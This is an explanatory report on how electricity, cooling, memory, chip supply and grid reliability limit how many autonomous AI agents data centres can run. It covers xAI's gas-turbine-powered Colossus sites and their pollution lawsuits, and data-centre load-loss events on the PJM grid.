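# How power, cost, dust and hardware limits constrain autonomous AI in real data centres

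## What an autonomous AI needs from a data centre

An autonomous AI system carries out long tasks with little or no human help. In 2026 most such systems are agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, writing text or code, calling software tools and reading the results until it finishes the task. The model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer must run to produce any output. For the most capable models, that computer fills one or more racks in a data centre, an industrial building with a heavy power supply, a cooling plant, fast network links and staff who replace broken hardware.

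Deployment friction refers to the physical and economic obstacles to running an existing model at scale. These obstacles determine how many copies of a capable model can run, for how long, and with how much human help. People use the word "autonomy" in three senses, and which obstacle matters depends on the sense.

An AI may work for a long time without human input. This depends mostly on the model's skill, but hardware also matters because an agent that has worked for hours has a long record to keep in memory, and longer runs cost more money. An AI may also run as thousands or millions of copies at once, and electricity, chips and memory limit how many can run. Finally, an AI may keep running without human upkeep, though no large system does this today. Parts in big clusters fail so often that technicians are always at work, and even a site with enough power for millions of agents still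 needs someone to replace failed components.

### From the grid connection to finished work

A data centre draws electricity through its grid connection, whose rated capacity limits how much the site may draw. Transformers lower the voltage to a level the building can use. Most of the power then goes to the computers, and the rest to pumps, fans and conversion losses. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity used by a site divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. PUE cannot fall below 1. At a PUE of 1.2, a site that draws 1.2 megawatts (MW) delivers 1 MW to its computers.

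Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, a survey of the physical side of AI, Cruzes (2026) puts the limit of air cooling alone at roughly 20–30 kilowatts (kW) per rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system packs 72 accelerators (chips for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs) into one rack. At 2 kW each, they would give off 144 kW, so operators pipe liquid to the chips. Cruzes argues that software can improve operations within a site's limits on power, cooling and space but cannot exceed those limits, and that accelerators are useless without both power and cooling.

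An accelerator sits in a server with ordinary processors and network equipment, which also draw power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the accelerator, holds the model's weights and working data. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The output comes in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word each.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses inference for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters. During prefill, the chips first process the whole input in parallel and store intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them. During decoding, they then generate one token at a time, and for each token they must read the model's weights, about 500 gigabytes, and each user's cache. One read of the weights serves all the users whose requests the rack processes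 together, so total output rises with the number of users until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In Epoch AI's simplified model, a GB200 rack reaches that point at about 870 users with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but at only 130 users with inputs of 25,000 tokens.

Agents have long inputs, which take up memory. In Epoch AI's example, 8,000 tokens of context take up about 280 megabytes of cache, so an agent 128,000 tokens into its work would hold roughly 4.5 GB. More than 85% of the agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, come from cached prompts, which are text the model has already processed, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. The figures cover only one platform, and the firm is an investor in it. Cached tokens take little computation to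 process, but they occupy memory for as long as the agent may need them. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how a system can therefore run out of memory capacity while its arithmetic units and memory bandwidth are both partly idle. Operators can move caches to slower memory or to disks, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, considers necessary for long conversations, though the transfer has to be efficient.

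Generating tokens does not yet reliably produce finished work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own offices, and none met its standard for an employee. The number of running agents therefore only shows how much work is being attempted.

### How many agents a gigawatt can run

The links of the chain multiply together:

**agents = (site power ÷ PUE ÷ watts per accelerator) × tokens per second per accelerator × utilisation × uptime ÷ tokens per second per agent**

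Watts per accelerator includes the chip's share of the power used by its server and the network. Utilisation is the share of achievable output that the site delivers under uneven demand, and uptime is the share of time the hardware works.

As an illustration with round numbers, a 1 gigawatt (GW) site with a PUE of 1.2 has 833 MW for computing, enough for about 417,000 accelerators at 2 kW each. If each accelerator produces 1,000 tokens per second, the site could produce 417 million tokens per second. Utilisation of 60% and uptime of 97% reduce this to about 242 million. If each agent uses 50 tokens per second, the site can run about 4.9 million agents at once. Each agent accounts for about 200 watts of the site's power, so an agent-hour, one hour of continuous work by one running copy, takes about 0.2 kilowatt-hours.

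The example's power figures are plausible. Epoch AI lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1.1 GW, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. That comes to 1.6 kW per H100-equivalent, including cooling, compared with 2.4 kW for the newer and much faster chip in the example. The comparison is loose because an H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, not a physical chip.

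The output per accelerator is much less certain. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs, which lowered its estimate for a GB200 rack with short inputs from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000, or about 5,600 per accelerator. For all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 accelerators sold by the end of 2025, it estimates a total output of 20 billion tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. Dividing these totals by the number of accelerators gives a sourced value for the formula. Epoch AI also uses 35 tokens per second as a rough minimum for acceptable service, which gives the formula a lower speed per agent. The values for PUE, watts, utilisation and uptime don't change.

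| Inputs | Tokens per second per accelerator | Tokens per second per agent | Agents at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 1,000 | 50 | 4.9 million |
| Epoch AI, 8,000-token inputs | 5,900 | 35 | 41 million |
| Epoch AI, 25,000-token inputs | 1,800 | 35 | 12 million |
| Epoch AI, 128,000-token inputs | 150 | 35 | 1 million |

Context length changes the result by a factor of forty, far more than any improvement to the data centre would. Full utilisation would add two thirds to the illustrative figure, perfect cooling (a PUE of 1) would add 20%, and perfect uptime would add 3%. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for real agents, because Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn that processes the whole input afresh, whereas an agent mostly reuses its cache.

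The table's estimate of 12 million agents can be checked against AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that does allow for reuse. It replays recorded coding sessions, with inputs averaging about 27,000 tokens and pauses for tool calls, while raising the number of simultaneous agents. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per accelerator on its GB300 system with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, at a service level of 30 tokens per second. It also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt. Scaling this up to 61 million per gigawatt would overstate a data centre's capacity, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* explains that the per-megawatt figures count only the measured power of the chip and its memory. Together, the two results imply about 940 watts per accelerator. When the power for servers, network and cooling is included, 417,000 accelerators with 57.5 agents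 each can run 24 million agents, or 14 million after utilisation and uptime. This is close to the table's estimate, though for a different model.

The generation of chip matters about as much as the context. On the same test, NVIDIA's older H200 supported 1.4 agents per accelerator, one forty-first of the GB300's figure. These are NVIDIA's own numbers, and they vary with the model. For throughput per megawatt on another agent workload, the company claims an advantage of up to 15 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times with the larger Kimi K3. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) cites Epoch AI's index of inference performance, which rates a single GB300 at 8 times an H200. In a check with Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half of what the index had modelled. An eightfold gain is the safer figure for general use, and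 even that is far more than an operator could gain from better cooling.

The number of agents a data centre can serve depends on the speed of each one, which is partly a choice. Artificial Analysis' service levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro range from 30 to 300 tokens per second, and a site that serves each agent ten times faster can serve at most a tenth as many. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects about a million copies by the end of 2027, each running at 500 words per second, or 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of a leading company's computing resources. The same total token output would support about 13 million agents at 50 tokens per second.

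### Epoch AI's counts of digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks that AI can already do. It put OpenAI's inference hardware at about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw three quarters of a gigawatt at New Carlisle's ratio. It combined a calculation based on that hardware with one based on ChatGPT's message counts, and the median was 19 trillion tokens a day. The illustrative gigawatt above produces 21 trillion. Both estimates rest on rough inputs, so their agreement supports only the order of magnitude.

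Epoch AI then converted tokens into digital workers. A person thinks at around 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. But according to data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. That reduces the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000. Most of the spread comes from the conversion, so more data about power or chips would not narrow it much.

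A year later, Epoch AI asked the same question about the whole industry, starting from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) took the HBM that manufacturers are due to ship from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-class accelerators it could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each could run. The abstract of the full study, on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, gives 33 million to 171 million simultaneous agents running on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Because agents work nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate their hours with those of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

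With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware would run about 1.9 billion agents. At 57.5 agents per accelerator, that implies about 33 million accelerators, each running between one and five frontier agents. A gigawatt could then run roughly 0.4 million to 2.2 million frontier agents, which makes the illustrative figure of 4.9 million look high for the best models and low for efficient ones. A shortage of accelerators that limits frontier agents to tens of millions would still allow ten to sixty times as many copies of a model one step down.

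### Ceilings and delays

At 2.4 kW each, 33 million accelerators need about 80 GW of site power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, one of the largest users, forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for itself in 2027. Li and Bye therefore warn that construction could delay when the hardware comes into use.

This limit is a delay, because it postpones the date at which a given number of agents can run and ends when someone builds the missing part. A ceiling stays in place regardless of time or spending. The PUE of 1 is a ceiling, though a harmless one. A grid connection acts as a ceiling for one site until the utility enlarges it, but it only delays an industry that can build elsewhere. Even at that site, the operator can run more agents on the same power by installing more efficient chips.

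Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, a tenfold shortfall would take a little under two years to close. Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents grew faster still, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, against 2.6 times for plain 8-bit arithmetic. Part of that growth was a one-off gain. In Epoch AI's model, capacity per chip rises 8 times from the H200 to the GB300 but only 2.2 times in the next step, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200. Cruzes stresses that grids, substations and permits move much more slowly than computing, so money alone does not determine where AI can run. His evidence concerns particular places and supports long local delays better than a cap on the world total.

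While a delay lasts, a shortage can raise prices or lead to rationing. For memory it has raised prices, and anyone who pays enough can still get the part. Four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and memory makers prioritise HBM for data centres over other products. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects upward pressure on memory contract prices to last through 2027. It forecasts a 303% rise in DRAM revenue for 2026, which reflects both higher prices and larger volumes.

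Using rough proxies, Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, and it expects the price of large models to rise as a result. Some of this pressure has led to rationing, which is harder to see from outside than a price rise. Anthropic, for example, cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded use at quiet ones. An agent that reaches its quota has to stop or wait, even if the price per token has not changed.

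## xAI's Colossus: getting electricity faster than the grid supplies it

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, opened two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, between 2024 and 2026. Both grew to hundreds of megawatts within months. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. xAI did not wait for the local grid to supply all the electricity that the sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, would need. It brought in gas turbines on trailers, added large batteries and connected substations as builders finished them. Engineers call this on-site generation, or behind-the-meter power, because the electricity does not pass through the utility's meter. The method saved xAI a long wait for the grid, and it led to a federal lawsuit that remained undecided in November 2026.

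### From 35 to 946 megawatts

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*, which reconstruct the growth of both sites from satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings. Epoch AI measures the sites by IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling.

| Date | Site | IT power | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Colossus 1 | 35 MW | First 25,000 H100-equivalents |
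| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 139 MW | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 30,000 B200s added |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 239 MW | About 110,000 GB200s |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 490 MW | 110,000 GB300s added |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW | At least 220,000 more GB300s |
| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | Third building complete |

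Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, where work began in late April 2024. SpaceX says in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share offering, that the first 100,000 chips came online in 122 days, and it cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data centre. Epoch AI's dates give 131 days, which is close enough to support the claim. But the comparison favours xAI, because the benchmark is for building on empty land and xAI started with an existing factory.

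SpaceX's claim that the first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days is harder to match with the satellite record. Land clearing beside an existing building began on 28 February 2025, and on 8 September workers had still not fully connected the turbines. The cluster therefore came online more than six months after clearing began, so the 91 days can cover only the last part of the work. SpaceX says the next 110,000 chips took 64 days. Both times are still short by industry standards.

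Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, still lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW, second to New Carlisle's 1,037 MW. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which would put Colossus 2 between 680 and 1,320 MW. The Colossus 2 estimate is probably better than most because it is based partly on chip counts from the prospectus. Estimates based on the visible cooling equipment and on the turbines are slightly lower, at about 850 MW and 900 MW respectively.

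Musk has promised around 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. At the 2 kW per chip implied by SpaceX's prospectus, the chips would need 2.4 GW, but Epoch AI projects only 1.5 GW for early 2027.

### Turbines, batteries and aircraft engines

At Colossus 1, xAI ran gas turbines while builders worked on the substations. In January 2025 it applied for air permits for 15 turbines it called permanent. That April the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposes the project, commissioned a flight with a thermal camera, and Gas Outlook reports that 33 of the site's 35 turbines were giving off heat. xAI later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.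 Epoch AI's images show a third substation connected to the building by February 2026.

xAI repeated the method for Colossus 2 on a larger scale. It put the turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, which Epoch AI suggests may have been a way to secure faster approval. Installation began on 1 August 2025. By April 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to the complaint described in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. An operator without a full grid supply needs some spare capacity, because a turbine that fails or goes in for maintenance has no utility behind it.

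The batteries are Tesla Megapacks, containers of lithium-ion cells, and SpaceX describes the installation as the first on a gigawatt scale. In a training run, many thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, so the load can jump by many megawatts faster than a turbine can follow. The batteries don't generate electricity, but they absorb these jumps and can power the site briefly if a turbine shuts down unexpectedly.

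The number of temporary, trailer-mounted turbines kept rising. Reuters counted 59 in July 2026, two of them at another site, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports 69 in October. Mississippi has separately permitted 41 permanent turbines, with a total capacity of nearly 1.2 GW according to Gameblog's *Elon Musk fait tourner son centre de données IA* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

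Eight of the permanent turbines are retired General Electric jet engines that ProEnergy, a company in Missouri, rebuilt to burn natural gas and drive a generator. Each produces up to 50 MW. Their main attraction is that they already exist, so the buyer doesn't have to wait for a factory to build new turbines. They burn more fuel per unit of electricity than modern power-plant turbines and pollute more. Mathur reports in *US AI data centres turn to retired jet engines* that the permit lets them emit carbon monoxide at twice the rate of the site's other turbines and sets a 25% higher limit for volatile organic compounds.

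Even the permanent plant can power the site only at its present size. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so the site's current 946 MW of IT power needs 1.1 to 1.3 GW in total. The 1,531 MW projected for February 2027 would need 1.8 to 2.1 GW. xAI will have to get the difference from the grid or from turbines that the March permit does not cover.

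### The dispute over permits

The Clean Air Act normally requires a company to get an air permit before it builds a large source of pollution. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator concluded that xAI's turbines didn't need one because they stood on trailers and were therefore "mobile" and "temporary". The exemption allowed them to run for up to 12 months. According to Mississippi Today, the regulator has since given some of them five more months because the permanent turbines are late.

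The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, gave notice in February 2026 that it would sue, and filed its case on 14 April. It asks the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits for them. It also seeks penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the data centre a matter of national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. She has not yet ruled on the request for a preliminary injunction, which could shut the turbines down before a trial.

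The permanent plant is also in dispute. *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that Mississippi issued the plant's permit on 10 March, one week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) appealed against the permit in April on behalf of the NAACP and two local groups.

Estimates of the pollution vary with the number of turbines and who makes the estimate. According to the complaint, the first 27 could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Reuters used manufacturers' data to calculate close to 2,500 tons for 30 units at Southaven, assuming that they run continuously at 80% of capacity. The NAACP's figure for the enlarged plant is more than 5,000 tons. WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution* reports that the turbines, many of them without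 pollution controls, emit more nitrogen oxides than any facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas.

The effect on the neighbourhood's air is less certain. According to Scientific American, a resident set up three monitors, and over four months their fine-particle readings exceeded the federal daily health standard about a third of the time. The monitors could not show how much of the pollution came from the power plant. A local coalition says at least ten schools are within two miles of the plant.

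Residents also complain about noise. According to Gameblog, people living a few hundred metres away describe a constant sound day and night, and three of them began a class action in June 2026 over noise and lost property value. Musk has offered to buy homes in the area, as many as 418 by some estimates, on terms that bar sellers from joining the legal action.

People elsewhere often object to data centres' water use. The cooling towers xAI installed at Colossus 1 get rid of heat by evaporating water. Colossus 2 mostly uses dry coolers, large arrays of fans that need little water but draw more power, so they make a site's electricity problem somewhat worse. Even so, SpaceX's prospectus lists drought, competition for local water supplies and restrictions on water use as possible limits on expansion.

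These objections have not stopped Colossus so far. The state approved the permanent plant three weeks after its only public hearing on the project, and the governor supports xAI's $20 billion investment as a source of jobs, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*.

### Why a grid connection takes years

A developer that wants grid power first files a request with the utility. The utility's engineers add the new load to a computer model of the network and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another piece of equipment has failed. They also have to plan for the load suddenly disconnecting, as large data centres sometimes do. If the study finds a weak point, the utility must design new lines or substations, settle who pays for them, acquire the land and permits, and build. The largest transformers are made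 to order, so delivery alone can take years. When one applicant withdraws, the engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it in the queue.

Connecting a 100 MW site to the grid in Northern Virginia takes about seven years, according to an International Energy Agency figure in TechRadar's *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life*. The region has the world's densest cluster of data centres, so its wait is probably longer than most. If construction takes two years, as in SpaceX's benchmark, the finished building could stand for five years without full power. An analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy says developers who use converted aircraft engines can have a data centre running in 24 months, about the same as that construction time.

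The length of the queues is a poor measure of how much electricity AI will need. A connection request costs little compared with a data centre, so a developer that wants one site can apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. Each utility then counts the same project in its own forecast. Other applicants have no customer or financing yet and hope to sell the connection once they have it.

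Figures for delayed projects have a similar weakness. TechRadar reports that by April 2026 developers had postponed or abandoned about half of all planned data centres, partly for lack of electricity. This figure combines postponed projects with abandoned ones, and electricity was only one of the causes. Single cases are easier to interpret. Microsoft, for example, withdrew as the main customer of a data centre in England because the utility could not guarantee enough power.

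National forecasts of data centre electricity use have been unstable. A July 2026 projection had data centres using 20% of US electricity by 2035 and was 83% higher than an estimate from seven months earlier. Forecasts that change this much can support the claim that demand is rising fast, but they are too unreliable to show how large a future shortfall would be.

The record of past growth is firmer. SpaceX states in its prospectus that US electricity generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. SpaceX has an interest in arguing that power on Earth is short, because it plans to put data centres in orbit and presents the sun as the only lasting solution. The United States generates roughly 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, so 3% growth adds about 130 terawatt-hours, enough for 15 GW of constant load across all uses. If the country hosts a large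 share of the roughly 80 GW of AI sites that the memory supply allows by the end of 2027, its generation has to grow faster than it has for decades, or much of the hardware will come into use late.

Slow grid connections hold back the training of new frontier models more than they hold back running additional copies of an existing model, though at a large enough scale they slow both. A large training run needs hundreds of megawatts in one place, or in a few places with very fast network links between them, while inference can spread over many smaller sites with spare capacity.

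### The cost of electricity and the cost of waiting

A one-gigawatt load running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an illustrative price of $80 per megawatt-hour, this costs about $0.7 billion. If the gigawatt covers only the IT equipment, a PUE of 1.4 raises the cost to about $1 billion.

Hardware costs far more than electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the 946 MW at Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, a plausible working life for the chips, that is $7.6 billion per gigawatt each year. Electricity then makes up 8% to 12% of the combined annual cost of capital and power, so doubling its price would raise the total by the same percentage, which would rarely make an operator cancel a site.

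The cost of waiting for power depends on which losses an operator counts. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips at the two Colossus sites, which draw a little over 500 MW based on the power figures above. At that rate, a gigawatt of capacity would bring in about $7 billion a quarter, so a three-month delay would lose as much revenue as the same gigawatt's electricity would cost over seven to ten years.

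This overstates the loss because much of the revenue may arrive later instead of disappearing, and because a developer that foresees the delay can put off buying the chips. A stricter estimate includes only the value lost while finished hardware sits idle, about $1.9 billion a quarter. Even by this count, a three-month wait costs as much as two or three years of electricity. An operator that could get power a year sooner could pay an extra $170 per megawatt-hour for five years, bringing the total price to three times the illustrative price, and still break even.

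xAI's purchases fit this calculation. Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO filing reveals nearly $3 billion investment in gas turbines* describes a large outlay by the standards of the power industry, but it equals only about 8% of what Colossus 2 has cost so far. The legal penalties are small by comparison as well. If a court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation at the maximum rate, xAI would owe $3.4 million a day, while Anthropic's rent brings in $41 million a day.

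For new hardware, then, getting power sooner matters much more than its price. This depends on today's high rents for computing and becomes less true as hardware ages. Once an operator has written off its chips, electricity becomes one of the main costs of running them, and its price can determine when the operator retires them. xAI got its electricity sooner by paying more for fuel and equipment, but it cannot pay to avoid an injunction, so the NAACP's request to stop the turbines threatens the site more than the fines do.

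### Whether the shortage can be overcome

Colossus is good evidence that a determined company can get around a slow grid, and others have followed. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, adopted gas turbines in 2025, and its developer, Crusoe, ordered 13 of ProEnergy's converted engines in April 2026, enough for up to 650 MW. The US Energy Information Administration estimated in January that the engines in 4,000 retired military jets at one base in Tucson could generate 40 GW, a figure Mathur takes from the New York Times. That is half of the 80 GW mentioned above, but someone would first have to convert thousands of old engines of various types and find gas to run them.

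Construction is also continuing. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking should reach a combined 9.1 GW of IT power by 2028, led by Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin with about 2.3 GW. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, so these plans are firmer than the requests in a utility's queue. They show that developers expect to get power for several sites larger than any running today.

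Developers now also face long waits for on-site generation equipment. The wait for some large gas turbines is more than five years, according to a report from Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, cited by The Vanguard USA. An executive at Mitsubishi Power, a turbine maker, has warned that much new generating capacity may not be available until 2031. A developer that orders a new turbine today might therefore save little time compared with waiting for the grid. xAI has begun making its own turbine blades to speed up generator production, Tom's Hardware reports, but its permanent turbines are still late. SpaceX's prospectus lists turbine supply, gas prices and possible stricter rules as risks to further growth.

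The quickest methods also work better for the first companies to use them than for later ones. The supply of trailer-mounted turbines and retired airliner engines is limited, and nearby residents and regulators learn more about the effects of such plants as more are built. President Trump has urged data centre operators to generate their own electricity, partly because people blame data centres for higher household bills. On-site plants can ease that complaint, but they put noise and exhaust next to people's homes.

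Musk said in August 2026 that xAI would expand its computing capacity sevenfold before the end of 2027. With present chips, Colossus 2 alone would then need more than 6 GW of IT power, about five times the capacity of the permanent plant. More efficient chips would reduce that, but probably not to a level the existing permit allows. If the courts decide that trailer-mounted turbines need air permits before they start, xAI and its imitators will lose the fastest part of the method and have to wait for permanent plants like the one at Southaven, which received its permit in March 2026 and will not be complete before 2027.

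## Data centres that drop off the grid: Virginia in 2024 and PJM in 2026

Large data centres have equipment that switches them from the grid to their own batteries and generators when the grid's voltage dips. In Northern Virginia, dozens of sites that each draw megawatts share the same lines. On 10 July 2024 and 22 July 2026, many of them switched within seconds of one another, leaving the grid with far more generation than demand.

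Voltage ride-through is the ability to stay connected to the grid during a brief dip in voltage. Data centres that lack it are a problem for the grid even when their computers keep running. Data centres that train large models can also disturb the grid in normal operation because their demand for power swings.

### How one broken part disconnected 1,500 MW

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit, or fault. Protective switches disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Many faults are brief, so utilities set these switches to reconnect a line automatically a few times. This fault was permanent, and each attempt to reconnect caused another voltage dip. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which writes reliability standards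 for North American grids, lists six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but voltage nearby fell to 25–40% of normal.

Data centres get through such dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). In the common type, batteries feed the computers until the voltage recovers, and the load then returns to the grid. In diesel rotary systems, a spinning flywheel supplies power until an engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the load back by hand. Some sites also had a control that counts dips and, after three within a minute, typically moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out".

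About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. The widely reported figure of 1,500 MW is the total, which did not all leave at once. All of it was data centre load, and NERC found that the data centres' own equipment had disconnected it. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that the utility's reconnection attempts and the data centres' counters were each set sensibly, but that nobody had coordinated them.

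Power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. When demand drops suddenly, generators speed up slightly and the grid's frequency rises above 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage rises too, because the lines carry less power while equipment that supports the voltage under heavy load, such as capacitor banks, is still connected. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and the voltage at 7% above its nominal level. Operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower the voltage. NERC considered neither peak dangerous, but pointed out that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of so much demand.

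### The larger event of July 2026

PJM Interconnection runs the largest US grid, which covers Washington, D.C., and all or parts of 13 states, including Virginia. It recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW of load in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility.

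At 07:56:09 a conductor pulled free of its metal sleeve, which had apparently overheated because of badly tightened bolts. The protection cleared each fault in two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. It tried to reconnect the line immediately, then again about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault, the same timing as in 2024. Dominion records the loss of 2,970 MW at 24 seconds and a further 1,099 MW at 91 seconds. PJM attributes the later loss to high voltage caused by the earlier one. The earlier loss followed several dips in quick succession, which is consistent with dip counters disconnecting the load, but the preliminary findings do not confirm this.

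The timing of the second wave is uncertain because PJM's data show the full drop in demand by 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for that wave. The size of the drop is clearer, with demand in Dominion's area falling 22%, from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW. This loss equalled about 60% of the combined maximum demand of the two main data centre clusters.

| | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
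| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Peak frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | Hours for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |

PJM ordered power stations to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. Capacitor banks disconnected, some automatically, and operators switched in reactors, which lower voltage. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a network of 1.4 million sensors registered voltage disturbances in the eastern United States and as far away as Chicago. PJM found no significant effect on reliability.

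Neither event came close to causing a blackout, but such losses are becoming larger and more frequent. According to Savalia, NERC counted two customer-initiated data centre losses of more than 1 GW in 2025 and many above 0.1 GW. Sites that share a design also tend to disconnect at the same voltage, so a cluster of them can drop off the grid together, like one very large customer.

### Why training makes demand swing

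The load jumps that xAI's batteries absorb recur in each round of training because accelerators use much more power while calculating than while waiting to exchange results. Saving a copy of the model or stopping a job can cause a larger drop in power use.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports power fluctuations of tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of accelerators change their power use together. Today's clusters are larger. If the first 110,000 accelerators at Colossus 2 each drew 2 kW, they would draw 220 MW in total, and a pause that halved their consumption would cut demand by 110 MW. This is an illustrative calculation, and the actual drop would depend on the model and the software.

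These swings are far smaller than the loss in July 2026, but they repeat. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier, Heath and colleagues (2025) warn that the swings could repeat at frequencies at which parts of the power system naturally oscillate, and damage equipment. Average consumption doesn't show these swings, and PJM (2026) describes data centres' energy use as nearly constant compared with ordinary daily and seasonal demand. Inference usually causes smaller swings than training because users' requests start and finish at different times.

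### Batteries, smoothing and their costs

Batteries such as xAI's Megapacks need to store little energy to even out these swings. If demand alternates each second between 50 MW above and 50 MW below its average, a battery supplies 50 megajoules (14 kilowatt-hours) at a time, less than most electric cars can store. But its electronics must handle 50 MW and reverse the flow of power every second, which determines much of the cost.

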